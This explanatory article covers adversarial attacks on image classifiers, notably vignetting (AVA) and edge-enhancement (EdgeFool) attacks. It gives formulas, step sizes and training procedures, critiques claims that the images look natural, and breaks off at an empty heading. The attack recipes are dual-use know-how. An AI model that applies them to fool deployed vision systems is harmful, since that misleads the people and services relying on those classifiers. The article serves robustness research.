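# Adversarial attacks that change an image's overall appearance: vignetting, edge enhancement and how the results look to people

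## Adversarial images with and without a limit on pixel change

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that an image classifier mislabels it while people still see the original content. The classifier is a neural network that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet, the photo collection used in most experiments in this area. Early research looked for changes too small to see and set a numerical limit on how much each pixel could change. A later group of attacks drops that limit and instead darkens a photograph's borders, sharpens its edges or shifts its colours or lightness, relying on the result looking like an ordinary picture. Most of these attacks date from 2019 to 2023, and researchers tested them on the convolutional networks of that time, which scan an image with small learned filters.

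### How a classifier arrives at a label

A colour photograph reaches the classifier as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The network turns these values into one score per class, known as a logit and written z. A function named softmax then converts the D scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_D))

A classifier labels an image with the class that has the highest probability. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a dog the scores 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for truck. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%, so the label is "dog".

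An attacker who wants any wrong label (an untargeted attack) only has to push some other class past the true one. The margin loss measures how far there is to go:

margin loss = z_true − (highest z among the other classes)

In the example, the dog score minus the cat score is 5 − 3 = 2. An alteration that lowers the dog score to 3.9 and raises the cat score to 4.1 changes the difference to −0.2. The classifier is wrong when the difference is below zero.

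An attacker can use gradients to find an alteration that makes the network misclassify an image. During training, the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the network's weights. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each pixel value went up slightly. One backward pass computes this for every pixel value, so finding a harmful direction takes little compute.

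### Attacks that cap or penalise the pixel change

The usual yardstick for the size of an alteration is an Lp norm. For an original x and an altered image x′ with d pixel values each,

‖x′ − x‖_p = (Σ |x′_i − x_i|^p)^(1/p)

The three most common measures of pixel change are L0, which counts the values that differ, L2, which is the ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞, which is the largest change to any single value. A norm-bounded attack limits one of these to a fixed number ε. With L∞ and ε = 8, for example, no red, green or blue value may change by more than 8 levels. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, still describes adversarial examples in terms of L2 and L∞ bounds.

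The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes a single step,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

where J is the loss used in training and ∇J its gradient with respect to the image. Every value moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The explanation for why so little is enough starts from a linear classifier, one that adds up weighted pixel values. If the n weights have average size m, the step shifts the score by εmn, and n is large. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so with weights averaging 0.0001 per level, moving each value by one level shifts the score by about 27. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it. In their best-known example, a change about the size of the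 smallest step in an 8-bit image turned a "panda" at 57.7% confidence into a "gibbon" at 99.3%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each round computes

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇J))

with a small step α. The projection Π pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. FGSM is the one-step case. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM), another baseline in this literature, takes repeated steps in much the same way. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no other attack working from gradients alone would do much better.

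All of this assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker can compute the target's gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit images and read the output. The attacker can instead make the images using a different classifier. These images sometimes transfer, meaning they fool the target too, because networks with different designs and training data often misclassify the same altered image. The white-box success rate is the share of images that fool the classifier used to make them, and the transfer rate is the share that also fool another classifier.

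Momentum variants of PGD aim at transfer. Instead of following the latest gradient g, they follow a running total,

m_(t+1) = μ · m_t + g / ‖g‖₁

and step along its sign, so that directions which persist over many rounds outweigh quirks of one position. The winning team in a 2021 contest that Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe used this rule with μ = 0.8. The team also applied random transformations to the input and smoothed the gradient, two further devices for improving transfer.

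Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) puts a price on the size of the change where the others cap it. As Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, give the formula, the attack looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖_p + c · (margin loss of x′)

The constant c sets how much weight fooling the classifier gets relative to staying close to the original image. The attacker has to search for a suitable c, which makes CW slow. Papers usually still group CW with the norm-bounded attacks because it selects images by the norm of their pixel change. Several attacks that change overall appearance keep CW's margin loss but replace the pixel norm with a different penalty.

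### Why the size of a pixel change says little about how it looks

A soft shadow can darken a pixel from a brightness of 200 to 160. That change of 40 levels is five times a customary limit of 8, yet when a whole corner of a photograph is darkened this way, a viewer sees ordinary shade. Slightly rotating or shifting an image can change pixel values even more. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two thumbnails that other researchers had slightly rotated or shifted. The pictures looked much the same, but at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values had changed, and the largest change was at least 87% of the full range.

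A change that is small in Lp distance can still alter what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can have this effect. Sharif and colleagues tested small Lp changes on 399 people, who had to name the content of small images. For handwritten digits, a team member edited about 4.5% of the pixels by hand, and viewers then gave the right digit only 3% of the time, compared with 95% for the untouched versions. For colour thumbnails under an L∞ limit of 0.1, accuracy fell from 91% to 36% when the attack was also designed to make the image look different. However, that limit is 25.5 levels on the 0–255 scale, about three times the customary 8, and the images were only 32 pixels wide. The result shows that a norm limit can fail to preserve an image's appearance, but not that a limit of 8 levels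 would fail on a full-sized photograph.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested people in conditions closer to normal viewing. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, pressed an arrow key to strengthen an alteration step by step, and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. People stopped at different norms for different kinds of alteration, which they would not have done if some Lp norm matched human vision. On the macaw, a uniform alteration (every value below 128 went up by the same step, and every other value went down) became noticeable at a median L2 distance of about 4,402, compared with about 1,049 for PGD noise. Spread evenly over the whole picture, these distances are roughly 8.5 and 2 levels per value, so the uniform alteration had to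 be about four times as large as the noise before people noticed it. They also noticed noise a good deal weaker than a limit of 8 would allow.

On the panda image, viewers noticed the uniform change at a median of 9.5 levels when it covered the whole picture, but at 6 levels when it covered only a central square. No Lp norm matches this result, because changing fewer pixels by the same amount never increases the distance. Sen and colleagues suspect that viewers noticed the square's border. If so, an attack that darkens part of a picture gradually should be harder to notice than one that changes a patch with a clear edge.

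If people who can compare an image with the original notice a uniform change of 9.5 levels, they will very probably notice the change of 40 in the shadow example, even though the shaded corner looks natural.

### What "unrestricted" means

An unrestricted attack sets no Lp limit on the pixel change and relies on the result looking natural. Researchers disagree about how natural it must look. The rules of Chen and colleagues' contest allow "large and visible modifications" as long as people still recognise the content. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such images on human viewers. The classifier must label the original image correctly but give the altered version a different label, while people must give both the same label. People's average rating of how modified the altered version looks must also stay within a small tolerance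 of their rating for real images, so an attack fails if its images look edited. Most authors use "unrestricted" more loosely, for any attack without an Lp limit.

Attacks called "unrestricted" usually still limit the change to the image in some way. Adversarial Colour Enhancement (ACE), which recolours an image with an adjustable filter, adds a penalty that grows as the filter's parameters move away from the setting that leaves the image unchanged. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the pixel norm with a bound on LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations for the original and altered images. Other attacks put an Lp limit on a compressed internal code that a generative model uses to rebuild the picture. Fazlija and colleagues count these as unrestricted because they don't directly limit the pixels. The contest winner did keep an L∞ limit on the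 pixels. The team tried limits between 4 and 64 levels and picked the smallest that also fooled a set of networks it had held back for checking.

Many of these attacks work in the Lab colour space, which describes a colour by its lightness, L, from 0 to 100, and two colour channels, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow). Unlike red, green and blue values, Lab separates lightness from hue. An attack can therefore sharpen or darken an image by changing only L, as the edge-enhancing attack EdgeFool does, or recolour it by changing a and b and leaving L unchanged, as ColorFool does.

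### Imperceptible, non-suspicious, or of good quality

Without a limit on pixel change, the claim that an attack "looks natural" needs another basis. Papers switch between three standards that require different tests.

An alteration is imperceptible if viewers cannot tell altered images from unaltered ones. In the strict test, viewers see the original beside the altered version or can switch between them, as in the study by Sen and colleagues. They concede that a human inspector may not have the original in practice. Fazlija and colleagues use a milder test, in which viewers rate single images and the altered ones must score like real ones.

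An image is non-suspicious if viewers may notice an edit but take it for ordinary photography or retouching. *Light as Deception* (2025), which fools image-and-text models by relighting photographs, repeats an argument it credits to Gilmer and colleagues (2018), that an image can stay inconspicuous without a strict limit on the change because nobody outside the laboratory has the original. A heavy vignette (darkened corners, from the lens or added later) can therefore be non-suspicious even when it is plainly visible. To test this, researchers have to ask people whether a picture looks tampered with, not just whether they still recognise its subject. Sharif and colleagues note that their own study measured whether people gave the same label and left open whether an attack was "inconspicuous".

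An image's quality is separate from whether it looks altered. A crisp, pleasing picture can be obviously retouched, and many unaltered ImageNet photographs are blurry and badly lit. In the 2021 contest, five people judged whether each pair of images had the same meaning and rated the quality on five levels, but neither question was about tampering. The winning images' average quality rating was 2.85 out of 5.

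### The case for leaving the norm behind

Researchers who propose unrestricted attacks usually argue that norm-bounded attacks, which limit pixel change, are too easy to stop. Fazlija and colleagues list three countermeasures against norm-bounded images, namely pre-processing that smooths out fine noise, adversarial training (training the network to label attacked images correctly), and methods that certify that no change below a given norm can alter the label. Shamsabadi and colleagues add that norm limits hinder transfer to other classifiers.

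The argument about training and certificates is partly true by construction. Mądry and colleagues define robustness against a chosen set of allowed changes, normally everything within ε, and a vignette of 40 levels lies outside that set. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the vignette, though a network without a guarantee may still give the right label. The contest complicates the argument about transfer. The winning team's norm-bounded method succeeded in 82.76% of attempts in the second stage, against large networks that it had not trained on and that blurred their inputs first. Its final settings allowed changes of up to 64 levels, so this doesn't prove that attacks with a limit of 8 transfer well, but it does suggest that the size of the limit matters as much as whether there is one. As for smoothing, a broad darkening contains little fine structure for a filter to remove, but sharpened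 edges are fine structure, so smoothing could just as well weaken an attack that uses them.

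## Vignetting: darkening the borders of an image

Nearly every lens causes some vignetting, and photographers often add more in editing to draw the eye to the middle of a picture. In *AVA*, Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021) turned the effect into an attack on image classifiers called the Adversarial Vignetting Attack. It uses the classifier's gradients to tune the settings of a formula for how a lens darkens a picture. A second version also tunes the brightness of each pixel separately. It fools the classifier far more often, but its darkening may not match anything a lens could produce.

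### Why lenses darken the corners

Goldman and Chen (2005) distinguish four causes of vignetting in *Vignette and Exposure Calibration and Compensation*. Natural vignetting results from geometry alone, because light reaching the corners of the sensor travels further and arrives at a slant, so less of it lands on each patch. Optical vignetting happens inside the lens, where the diaphragm (the adjustable opening) and other lens parts block some of the slanting light. Mechanical vignetting comes from an object in front of the lens, such as a hood that is too long. Pixel vignetting affects only digital cameras, whose light-sensitive cells sit at the bottom of small wells with walls that block some of the slanting light.

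The strength of vignetting depends on the lens and its settings. Goldman and Chen found that even good lenses of fixed focal length pass 30% to 40% less light to the corners than to the centre at their widest opening. One 100 mm lens had almost no vignetting at small openings, but at its widest the corners got only 60% as much light as the centre. Zoom lenses can be worse, and in extreme cases the corners get about an eighth as much light as the centre. Goldman and Chen call a 20% drop "visually subtle", even in a row of overlapping photographs, where viewers can compare one picture's edge with the next picture's middle.

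### The lens formula

AVA multiplies the original image x by a mask V, pixel by pixel:

x′ = x × V, with V = A × G × T

Where V is 1, the pixel keeps its value, and where V is 0.5, it drops to half. The three factors come from *Can We Calibrate a Camera Using an Image of a Flat, Textureless Lambertian Surface?* (Kang and Weiss, 2000), a study of how to work out a camera's properties from a photograph of a blank sheet of paper.

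The off-axis factor A covers natural vignetting. Take a patch of paper that the lens sees at an angle θ from straight ahead. Seen from the side, the patch looks narrower by a factor of cos θ, and so does the lens opening as seen from the patch. The distance between them is longer by 1/cos θ, which costs another cos² θ because light thins out with the square of distance. Together these make cos⁴ θ, which is about 87% at 15° and 56% at 30°. If f is the focal length and R the distance of a pixel from the image centre, then cos θ = f/√(f² + R²), and the factor becomes

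A = 1 / (1 + (R/f)²)²

A short focal length, which gives a wide view, therefore means darker corners.

The geometric factor stands for light that parts of the lens block:

G = 1 − αR

The number α sets how fast the blocking grows towards the edge. Kang and Weiss use this straight line as an approximation for small angles and note that the true expression is much more complicated.

The tilt factor T describes what happens when the sheet of paper does not face the camera squarely. With u and v as a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, τ as the angle of tilt and χ as the direction of the axis around which the sheet tilts, Kang and Weiss derive

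T = cos τ · (1 + (tan τ / f) · (u sin χ − v cos χ))³

The near side of the sheet is brighter than the far side. *Single-Image Vignetting Correction*, which uses an extended form of the same model to remove vignettes, notes that tilt isn't a property of the imaging system. In a photograph of a street or an animal, T changes the brightness gradually across the picture. It can also make pixels brighter than they were originally. With 1/f = 0.5, a tilt of 10° brightens a point at distance 1 on one side by 27% and darkens the opposite point by 25%.

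As an example of the whole mask, let 1/f = 0.5 and α = 0.5, with no tilt and the corners at R = 1. A pixel that was originally 200 then changes as follows.

| Position | R | A | G | V | New pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 133 |
| Corner | 1 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 64 |

Setting R = 1 at the corners is an assumption, because Tian and colleagues start their attack from f = 1 and give no unit for R. Kang and Weiss measure distances in pixels, but they simulate focal lengths of 250 to 1,000. If R were in pixels with f = 1, a point 100 pixels from the centre would keep about a hundred-millionth of its brightness, and nearly the whole picture would be black. So R must be on a scale where the corners lie at a distance of roughly 1, which is the convention Goldman and Chen use for their measurements.

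A mask value of 0.32 also darkens an image more than a comparison with real lenses suggests, because the lens figures describe light and AVA multiplies finished pixel values. Pixel values are not proportional to light. On a typical camera curve, they grow with the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so a lens that loses 40% of the light at the corner turns a pixel of 200 into about 159. AVA's mask turns it into 64, and a lens would have to lose about 92% of the light to do the same. Goldman and Chen apply the falloff before the camera's curve, and Kang and Weiss assume a camera without such a curve. AVA applies it after the curve, which makes its corners darker than those of a lens with the same settings.

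The model is rough even in Kang and Weiss's own tests. When they photographed real paper with two cameras, their method gave focal lengths 7% and 20% below those from a standard calibration, and in one case a tilt of 0.3° where the calibration gave 40°. They suspect that the simplified blocking term caused much of the error. Goldman and Chen say that the cos⁴ law fits real lenses poorly and instead describe the falloff with a polynomial in R², R⁴ and R⁶. A mask that follows AVA's formula exactly is therefore a stylised vignette that does not reproduce the behaviour of a particular camera. It may well still convince viewers, since people do not know the exact falloff curves of lenses.

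### Four adjustable numbers

The first version of the attack tunes only the four settings of the formula, namely 1/f, α, τ and χ. Tian and colleagues call it radial-isotropic (RI-AVA), because without tilt all pixels at the same distance from the centre darken equally. It looks for the settings that make this quantity as large as possible:

J(x × V) − λ_f · (penalty for a short focal length) − λ_α · (penalty for a large α)

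J is the training loss, as in FGSM. The two penalties, whose weights λ_f and λ_α are both 1, favour a weak vignette. The search runs as follows.

1. Set 1/f to 1 and the other three numbers to 0, so that at first only the factor A darkens the image.
2. Build the mask, multiply the image by it and pass the result through the classifier.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to each of the four numbers.
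4. Move each number by a fixed step in the direction that raises the objective. The step is 0.0125 for the focal-length term and for α, and 0.01 for the two angles.
5. Stop when the classifier gives a wrong label, or after 40 rounds.

1/f and α also have a limit of 0.5, and the angles have a limit of π/6 (30°). The limit on 1/f presumably applies to its change, because it starts at 1, which is above 0.5. Forty steps of 0.0125 add up to 0.5, so 1/f and α can just reach their limits. The angles can move by at most 0.4 radians (about 23°), so they never reach theirs.

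These limits are a kind of norm bound on the lens settings rather than on the pixels, and they allow strong effects. At α = 0.5, the blocking term removes half the brightness at the corner, while the largest α in Kang and Weiss's simulations removes about 18%. The search also starts from a strong effect. With the corners at R = 1, the initial setting 1/f = 1 reduces a corner pixel to a quarter of its value.

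### One free value per pixel

The second version, radial-anisotropic AVA (RA-AVA), keeps the four numbers but turns G into a grid with a separate value for every pixel, all of which the attack can adjust. A 224-by-224-pixel image, the usual input size for such networks, has 50,176 of these values. Tian and colleagues made the change to raise the success rate and help the images fool other classifiers too.

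To keep the result looking like a vignette, they draw a closed curve around the image centre. Inside the curve, a penalty pulls G towards the lens formula 1 − αR. Outside it, G may take whatever values mislead the classifier. Their argument for this split is that a vignette darkens the outer part of a picture anyway, so a viewer is less likely to notice an irregular pattern there. The objective gains one more term,

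− λ_g · (difference between G and 1 − αR, over the pixels inside the curve)

with λ_g again set to 1.

The curve can move during the attack. Shrinking it frees more pixels and makes the classifier easier to fool. Tracking a moving curve point by point is awkward, particularly if it splits or two pieces merge, so Tian and colleagues use a level-set method. This treats G as a landscape whose height at each pixel is that pixel's mask value. The curve is the contour line at a chosen height z, and the pixels inside it are those where G is above z. When the attack changes G, the contour moves, splits or merges without having to be tracked separately. A step function, which is 1 above the contour and 0 below it, switches the penalty on and off. A true step has no useful gradient, so in practice the attack needs a smoothed one.

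Because G does both jobs, a large enough departure from the lens formula can remove the penalty meant to prevent it. Suppose z is 0.9 and a pixel has a mask value of 0.95. The penalty keeps that value near the lens formula. But if the classifier's gradient is strong enough to push the value down to 0.89, the pixel leaves the inner region and the penalty no longer applies to it.

The rule is weaker still with the settings Tian and colleagues report. They set z to 1.0, and since α starts at 0, G starts at 1 everywhere. No pixel lies above the contour, so the inner region is initially empty. Taken literally, the penalty can then act only on pixels that the attack has brightened beyond 1, and it doesn't constrain darkened pixels at all. The penalty does have some effect, because the success rate fell when Tian and colleagues increased λ_g. But it is hard to see how these settings would keep the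 middle of the picture close to a real vignette, unless the experiments used a different z.

The search is otherwise the same as before. In each round, every value of G moves up or down by 0.0125, depending on the sign of its own gradient, and the attack again stops at the first wrong label or after 40 rounds.

### How often each version fools the network

Tian and colleagues tested both versions on three collections of images. The first, which they call DEV, comes from an adversarial-attack contest at the NIPS 2017 conference and contains photographs with ImageNet labels. CIFAR10 has images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet has images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. The targets were four convolutional networks with ordinary training and no defence against attacks: ResNet50, EfficientNet-B0, DenseNet121 and MobileNet-V2. The white-box success rates, in per cent, were:

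| Images | Version | ResNet50 | EfficientNet | DenseNet | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | RI-AVA | 9.36 | 14.95 | 13.07 | 20.68 |
| NIPS 2017 | RA-AVA | 96.77 | 98.34 | 99.22 | 99.18 |
| CIFAR10 | RI-AVA | 6.17 | 9.53 | 6.73 | 12.52 |
| CIFAR10 | RA-AVA | 35.95 | 74.15 | 45.80 | 84.66 |
| Tiny ImageNet | RI-AVA | 21.56 | 25.54 | 22.18 | 33.77 |
| Tiny ImageNet | RA-AVA | 69.44 | 90.23 | 76.98 | 96.92 |

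On the NIPS 2017 photographs, tuning the lens formula fooled ResNet50 less than 10% of the time. Letting G vary freely raised the rate to 96.77%. The rate also jumped for every other network and image collection, though by less on CIFAR10.

The search may contribute little even to the 9.36%. RI-AVA starts from an image that the factor A has already darkened, and Tian and colleagues give no success rate for a fixed vignette that isn't tuned against the network. In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu (2023) changed the brightness of ImageNet pictures without any attack, and ResNet50's accuracy fell from 85.75% to 79.99% at the lowest brightness setting and to 59.60% at the highest. Hu's brightness scale does not convert into mask values, so the two experiments can't be compared exactly, but a loss of about six points from darkening alone is of the same order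 as RI-AVA's result.

However, 9.36% is not the highest success rate that adjusting four numbers could achieve, because Tian and colleagues chose their settings to balance success against image quality. When they loosened the limit on α, the success rate rose, and they conclude that a stronger vignette fools the network more often. When they raised the limit on the focal length f, the success rate fell, which is harder to interpret because a wider range of choices should not hurt an attack. The most likely explanation is that a larger f weakens the vignette. An attacker who accepted nearly black corners could surely beat 9.36%, but those corners would also hide part of the subject from people.

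On the NIPS 2017 images, RA-AVA comes close to the success rates of ordinary noise attacks. PGD with momentum fooled the four networks in 99.78% to 100% of cases, and Carlini and Wagner's attack did so every time. On CIFAR10 the gap is wide for some networks. Against ResNet50, momentum PGD reached 80.78% and RA-AVA 35.95%. Tian and colleagues expected RA-AVA to succeed less often than noise attacks because a vignette puts more constraints on the change. They also describe it as less successful than a momentum attack that smooths its gradients to improve transfer, but RA-AVA did better in eight of their twelve comparisons. It also beat cAdv, an attack that recolours images, in all twelve.

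### Why the free mask works so much better

The formulas suggest that this is because a smooth mask moves neighbouring pixels together, while the direction that raises the loss often differs between them, so much of the effect cancels out. For example, if raising the mask values of four adjacent pixels changes the loss at rates of +3, −2, +1 and −3, moving all four together by 0.0125 changes the loss by only 0.0125, while moving each by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss increases it by 0.1125, nine times as much. With tens of thousands of pixels, the difference is far larger. Goodfellow and colleagues explain noise attacks by the same adding up of effects across pixels.

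The results for different image sizes fit this explanation. RA-AVA's success rises with the number of pixels for all four networks, from CIFAR10 through Tiny ImageNet to the NIPS 2017 photographs. RI-AVA, which has four adjustable numbers whatever the image size, doesn't follow this pattern and does best on Tiny ImageNet. However, image size can't explain the whole increase for RA-AVA, because the collections also differ in their number of classes, and a network with 1,000 labels has more possible wrong answers than one with ten.

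### Whether the result is still vignetting

A vignette looks natural because brightness falls off gradually from the centre and viewers have seen many photographs like it. RA-AVA's objective has no term that keeps neighbouring values of G similar, and none of the four limits applies to G. Apart from the weak pull towards the lens formula, G is constrained only by the number of rounds, which lets each value move at most 0.5 from its start. Within that range, an attacker could express almost any pattern of lighter and darker pixels as a "vignetting mask" by dividing the altered picture by the original. In this sense RA-AVA is close to PGD, except that its noise is multiplied with the pixel values instead of added to them.

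The attack also permits considerable changes. One step of 0.0125 moves a pixel with a value of 200 by 2.5 levels, so after four rounds the pixel can have moved 10 levels, more than the customary L∞ limit of 8. After 40 rounds it can have moved 100. Most images probably change much less, because the attack ends at the first wrong label and white-box attacks often need only a few rounds. Tian and colleagues do not report how many rounds a typical image took.

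Some features of the mask do make its noise less conspicuous than PGD's. All three colour values of a pixel are multiplied by the same factor, so the pattern changes brightness but barely changes hue, and black areas stay black. The same step in G also moves a corner pixel by fewer levels, because the lens factor A has already darkened the corners. If A is 0.25 there, a pixel that was originally 200 moves by about 0.6 levels per round, compared with 2.5 at the centre. This supports the idea of hiding the pattern in the dark outer region, provided the attack concentrates its changes there.

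Tian and colleagues call the images imperceptible to humans, arguing that people regard a vignette as part of a photograph and would not bother to correct it. This argument supports only the claim that the images are non-suspicious. It applies well to RI-AVA, whose masks follow the lens formula throughout. For RA-AVA, it applies only to the smooth part of the darkening, while most of the attack's ability to fool the network seems to come from the irregular part. Viewers in Sen and colleagues' study noticed noise much sooner than a uniform change, so people may still notice fine variations within a familiar vignette.

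As evidence, Tian and colleagues offer two automatic quality scores and example pictures that they describe as smooth and realistic. They did not test human viewers. They also did not try masks between the two extremes, such as Goldman and Chen's polynomial with three coefficients or a smooth surface controlled by a few dozen points. Testing such masks would show how much irregularity the attack needs. The version that works has not yet been shown to look natural, while the clearly natural version seldom works. The fine pattern may also explain why an automatic brightness correction undid only part of RA-AVA's damage, since evening out the corners would leave most of that pattern in place.

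### Related optical effects

Vignetting is one of several photographic faults that researchers have turned into attacks. Tian and colleagues cite earlier attacks that imitate rain, haze, wrong exposure, motion blur and the uneven brightness of medical scans, and *Light as Deception* similarly relights a scene. Lens faults can also cause errors without an attacker. In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) blurred ImageNet pictures as imperfect lenses do and found that networks performed very differently on these blurs than on the simple disc-shaped blur common in robustness tests. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding such lens blurs to the training images made networks more robust.

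## Edge enhancement: training a small network on each image

An ordinary vignette is smooth and lacks the fine pattern that lets AVA fool a network, but ordinary sharpening does change fine detail. For example, a photo editor sharpens a dog's coat by making light hairs lighter and dark hairs darker, and an attacker can make the same edit while varying how much each hair changes. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) built an attack on this idea in *EdgeFool*. Their later attack, FilterFool, extends it to filters that change brightness and also tries to make the classifier's mistakes more serious. Both attacks train a small neural network separately for every image.

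### Splitting the picture into structure and detail

EdgeFool treats an image x as the sum of two layers:

x = S + D

A smoothing filter produces the structure S, which contains the broad regions and the borders between them. Subtracting S from the image gives the detail D, such as hair, fabric or grain.

Smoothing with a plain blur, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, softens the borders of objects as well as their texture. Part of every border then ends up in the detail layer, and amplifying that layer leaves a halo around the object. Farbman, Fattal and colleagues explain in *Edge-Preserving Decompositions for Multi-Scale Tone and Detail Manipulation* that if the smoothed copy instead has sharper edges than the original, amplifying the detail produces gradient reversals, thin strips beside an edge where the brightness changes in the wrong direction. They argue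 that no filter can avoid both faults completely, because nobody can say for certain which edges in a picture count as structure.

EdgeFool uses a filter called L0 smoothing. Just as the L0 norm counts changed values, this filter counts the places where neighbouring pixels differ, and it produces an image that has few such places but stays close to the original. For example, a row of six pixels with lightness values 50, 52, 51, 80, 81 and 79 has five such places, because every pixel differs from the next. The smoothed row 51, 51, 51, 80, 80, 80 has only one, and each value is within 1 of the original. The smoothed row keeps the border between the dark and light halves, and the detail layer is −1, +1, 0, 0, +1, −1.

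L0 smoothing also makes major edges steeper, according to the supplement to *Fast End-to-End Trainable Guided Filter*, the source of EdgeFool's network design. Based on Farbman and colleagues' account, strongly amplified detail could therefore show gradient reversals along object outlines.

### Amplifying the detail

EdgeFool converts the picture to the Lab colour space and changes only the lightness L. With S and D now standing for the lightness of the two layers, the printed formula is

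new L = [56 + 100 · f((S − 56)/100, 1)] + 100 · f(D/100, 15)

f(a, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ab)) − 0.5

The function f is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, shifted so that it passes through zero and levels off at −0.5 and 0.5. The second number, b, sets how steep it is. Farbman and colleagues use a sigmoid for the same purpose because multiplying the detail by a large factor would push many pixels past pure white or pure black, where the software would have to cut them off. A sigmoid amplifies small details strongly and large ones less.

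With a slope of 15, a detail of 5 lightness units becomes 17.9 units, because f(0.05, 15) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.75)) − 0.5 = 0.179. Other values change as follows.

| Original detail | Amplified detail | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 31.8 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 45.3 | 2.3 |

The structure goes through the same function with a slope of 1. Near its middle, this sigmoid rises by only a quarter of a unit for each unit of input, so a region 20 units lighter than the midpoint of 56 ends up only 5 units lighter. Black (0) becomes 42 and white (100) becomes 67. Taken literally, the formula turns every photograph into a flat grey picture with heavy texture on top.

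The formula may omit a step. Farbman and colleagues' tool for adjusting tone uses an equation of the same form, and they describe its sigmoid as "appropriately shifted and normalized". EdgeFool's equation includes the shift but no normalisation. One obvious way to normalise is to rescale each curve so that an input of 0.5 gives an output of 0.5. This multiplies the slope-1 curve by 4.08 and the slope-15 curve by 1.001, so the structure keeps almost exactly its original contrast and the detail grows as in the table. A pixel in dark fur with a structure of 16 and a detail of 5 has an original lightness of 21. The printed formula raises this to 64, a light grey, while the rescaled version raises it to about 34.

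Two statements in the papers fit the rescaled version better, though neither is conclusive. Shamsabadi and colleagues describe EdgeFool's pictures as having enhanced details and natural colours, which would be an odd description of an image without blacks or whites. They also report in the FilterFool paper that ordinary filters, including one with this sigmoid, change pixel values less than colour attacks such as ColorFool do. The sigmoid and its three settings (56, 1 and 15) come from *Image Smoothing via Unsupervised Learning* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which lists detail enhancement among the uses of smoothing filters. Anyone who rebuilds EdgeFool from the printed equation should check that dark areas stay dark.

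EdgeFool then combines the changed L channel with the original a and b channels and converts the result to red, green and blue. Keeping a and b prevents the random recolouring that some other attacks produce, but it doesn't guarantee that colours look the same. Farbman and colleagues, who also edit only the lightness channel, found that strong edits visibly changed the colours, and they had to correct the saturation by hand.

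### Training until the label changes

So far this is ordinary photo editing. The attack comes in through the smoothing step. EdgeFool doesn't use the output of the L0 filter directly but trains a network to imitate it, and the network can deviate from the filter wherever that helps to fool the classifier. For each image, the procedure is:

1. Run the L0 filter once and keep its output as a target.
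2. Pass the original image through the network, which returns its own smoothed copy S.
3. Subtract S from the image to get D, apply the formula for the new L, and convert the result to an ordinary colour image.
4. Pass that image through the classifier and compute the margin loss.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce 10 × (squared difference between S and the target) + margin loss, and go back to step 2.

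Training stops when the classifier gives a different label and the smoothing error is below 0.0005. The paper writes the error as a sum over all pixels, but the limit makes more sense as an average, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. An average would allow a typical error of √0.0005 ≈ 0.022 per pixel, or about 5.7 levels out of 255. A sum over the whole picture would allow only a few hundredths of a level per pixel, which would leave the attack almost no room to change the image.

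An error of 5.7 levels is below the customary L∞ limit of 8, but it applies to the smoothed copy, and later steps enlarge it in the final image. If the network makes S one unit too light at some pixel, D is one unit too dark there, and the steep sigmoid multiplies that error by up to 3.75. The structure term offsets between a quarter of a unit and one unit, depending on whether the sigmoid is rescaled, so the final pixel is roughly 2.7 to 3.5 units too dark. At the typical error that the limit allows, a pixel with little detail of its own would move by 6 to 8 lightness units, or about 15 to 20 levels in a grey area, in addition to the intended sharpening.

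Much of EdgeFool's effect on the classifier may come from these amplified smoothing errors, although its name suggests that stronger edges are responsible. People are more likely to overlook the errors where the picture already has texture, such as in fur, than in a clear sky. The smoothing term in the network's loss doesn't favor textured areas, however, because it penalizes an error in the sky as much as an equal error in fur.

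### A network for a single image

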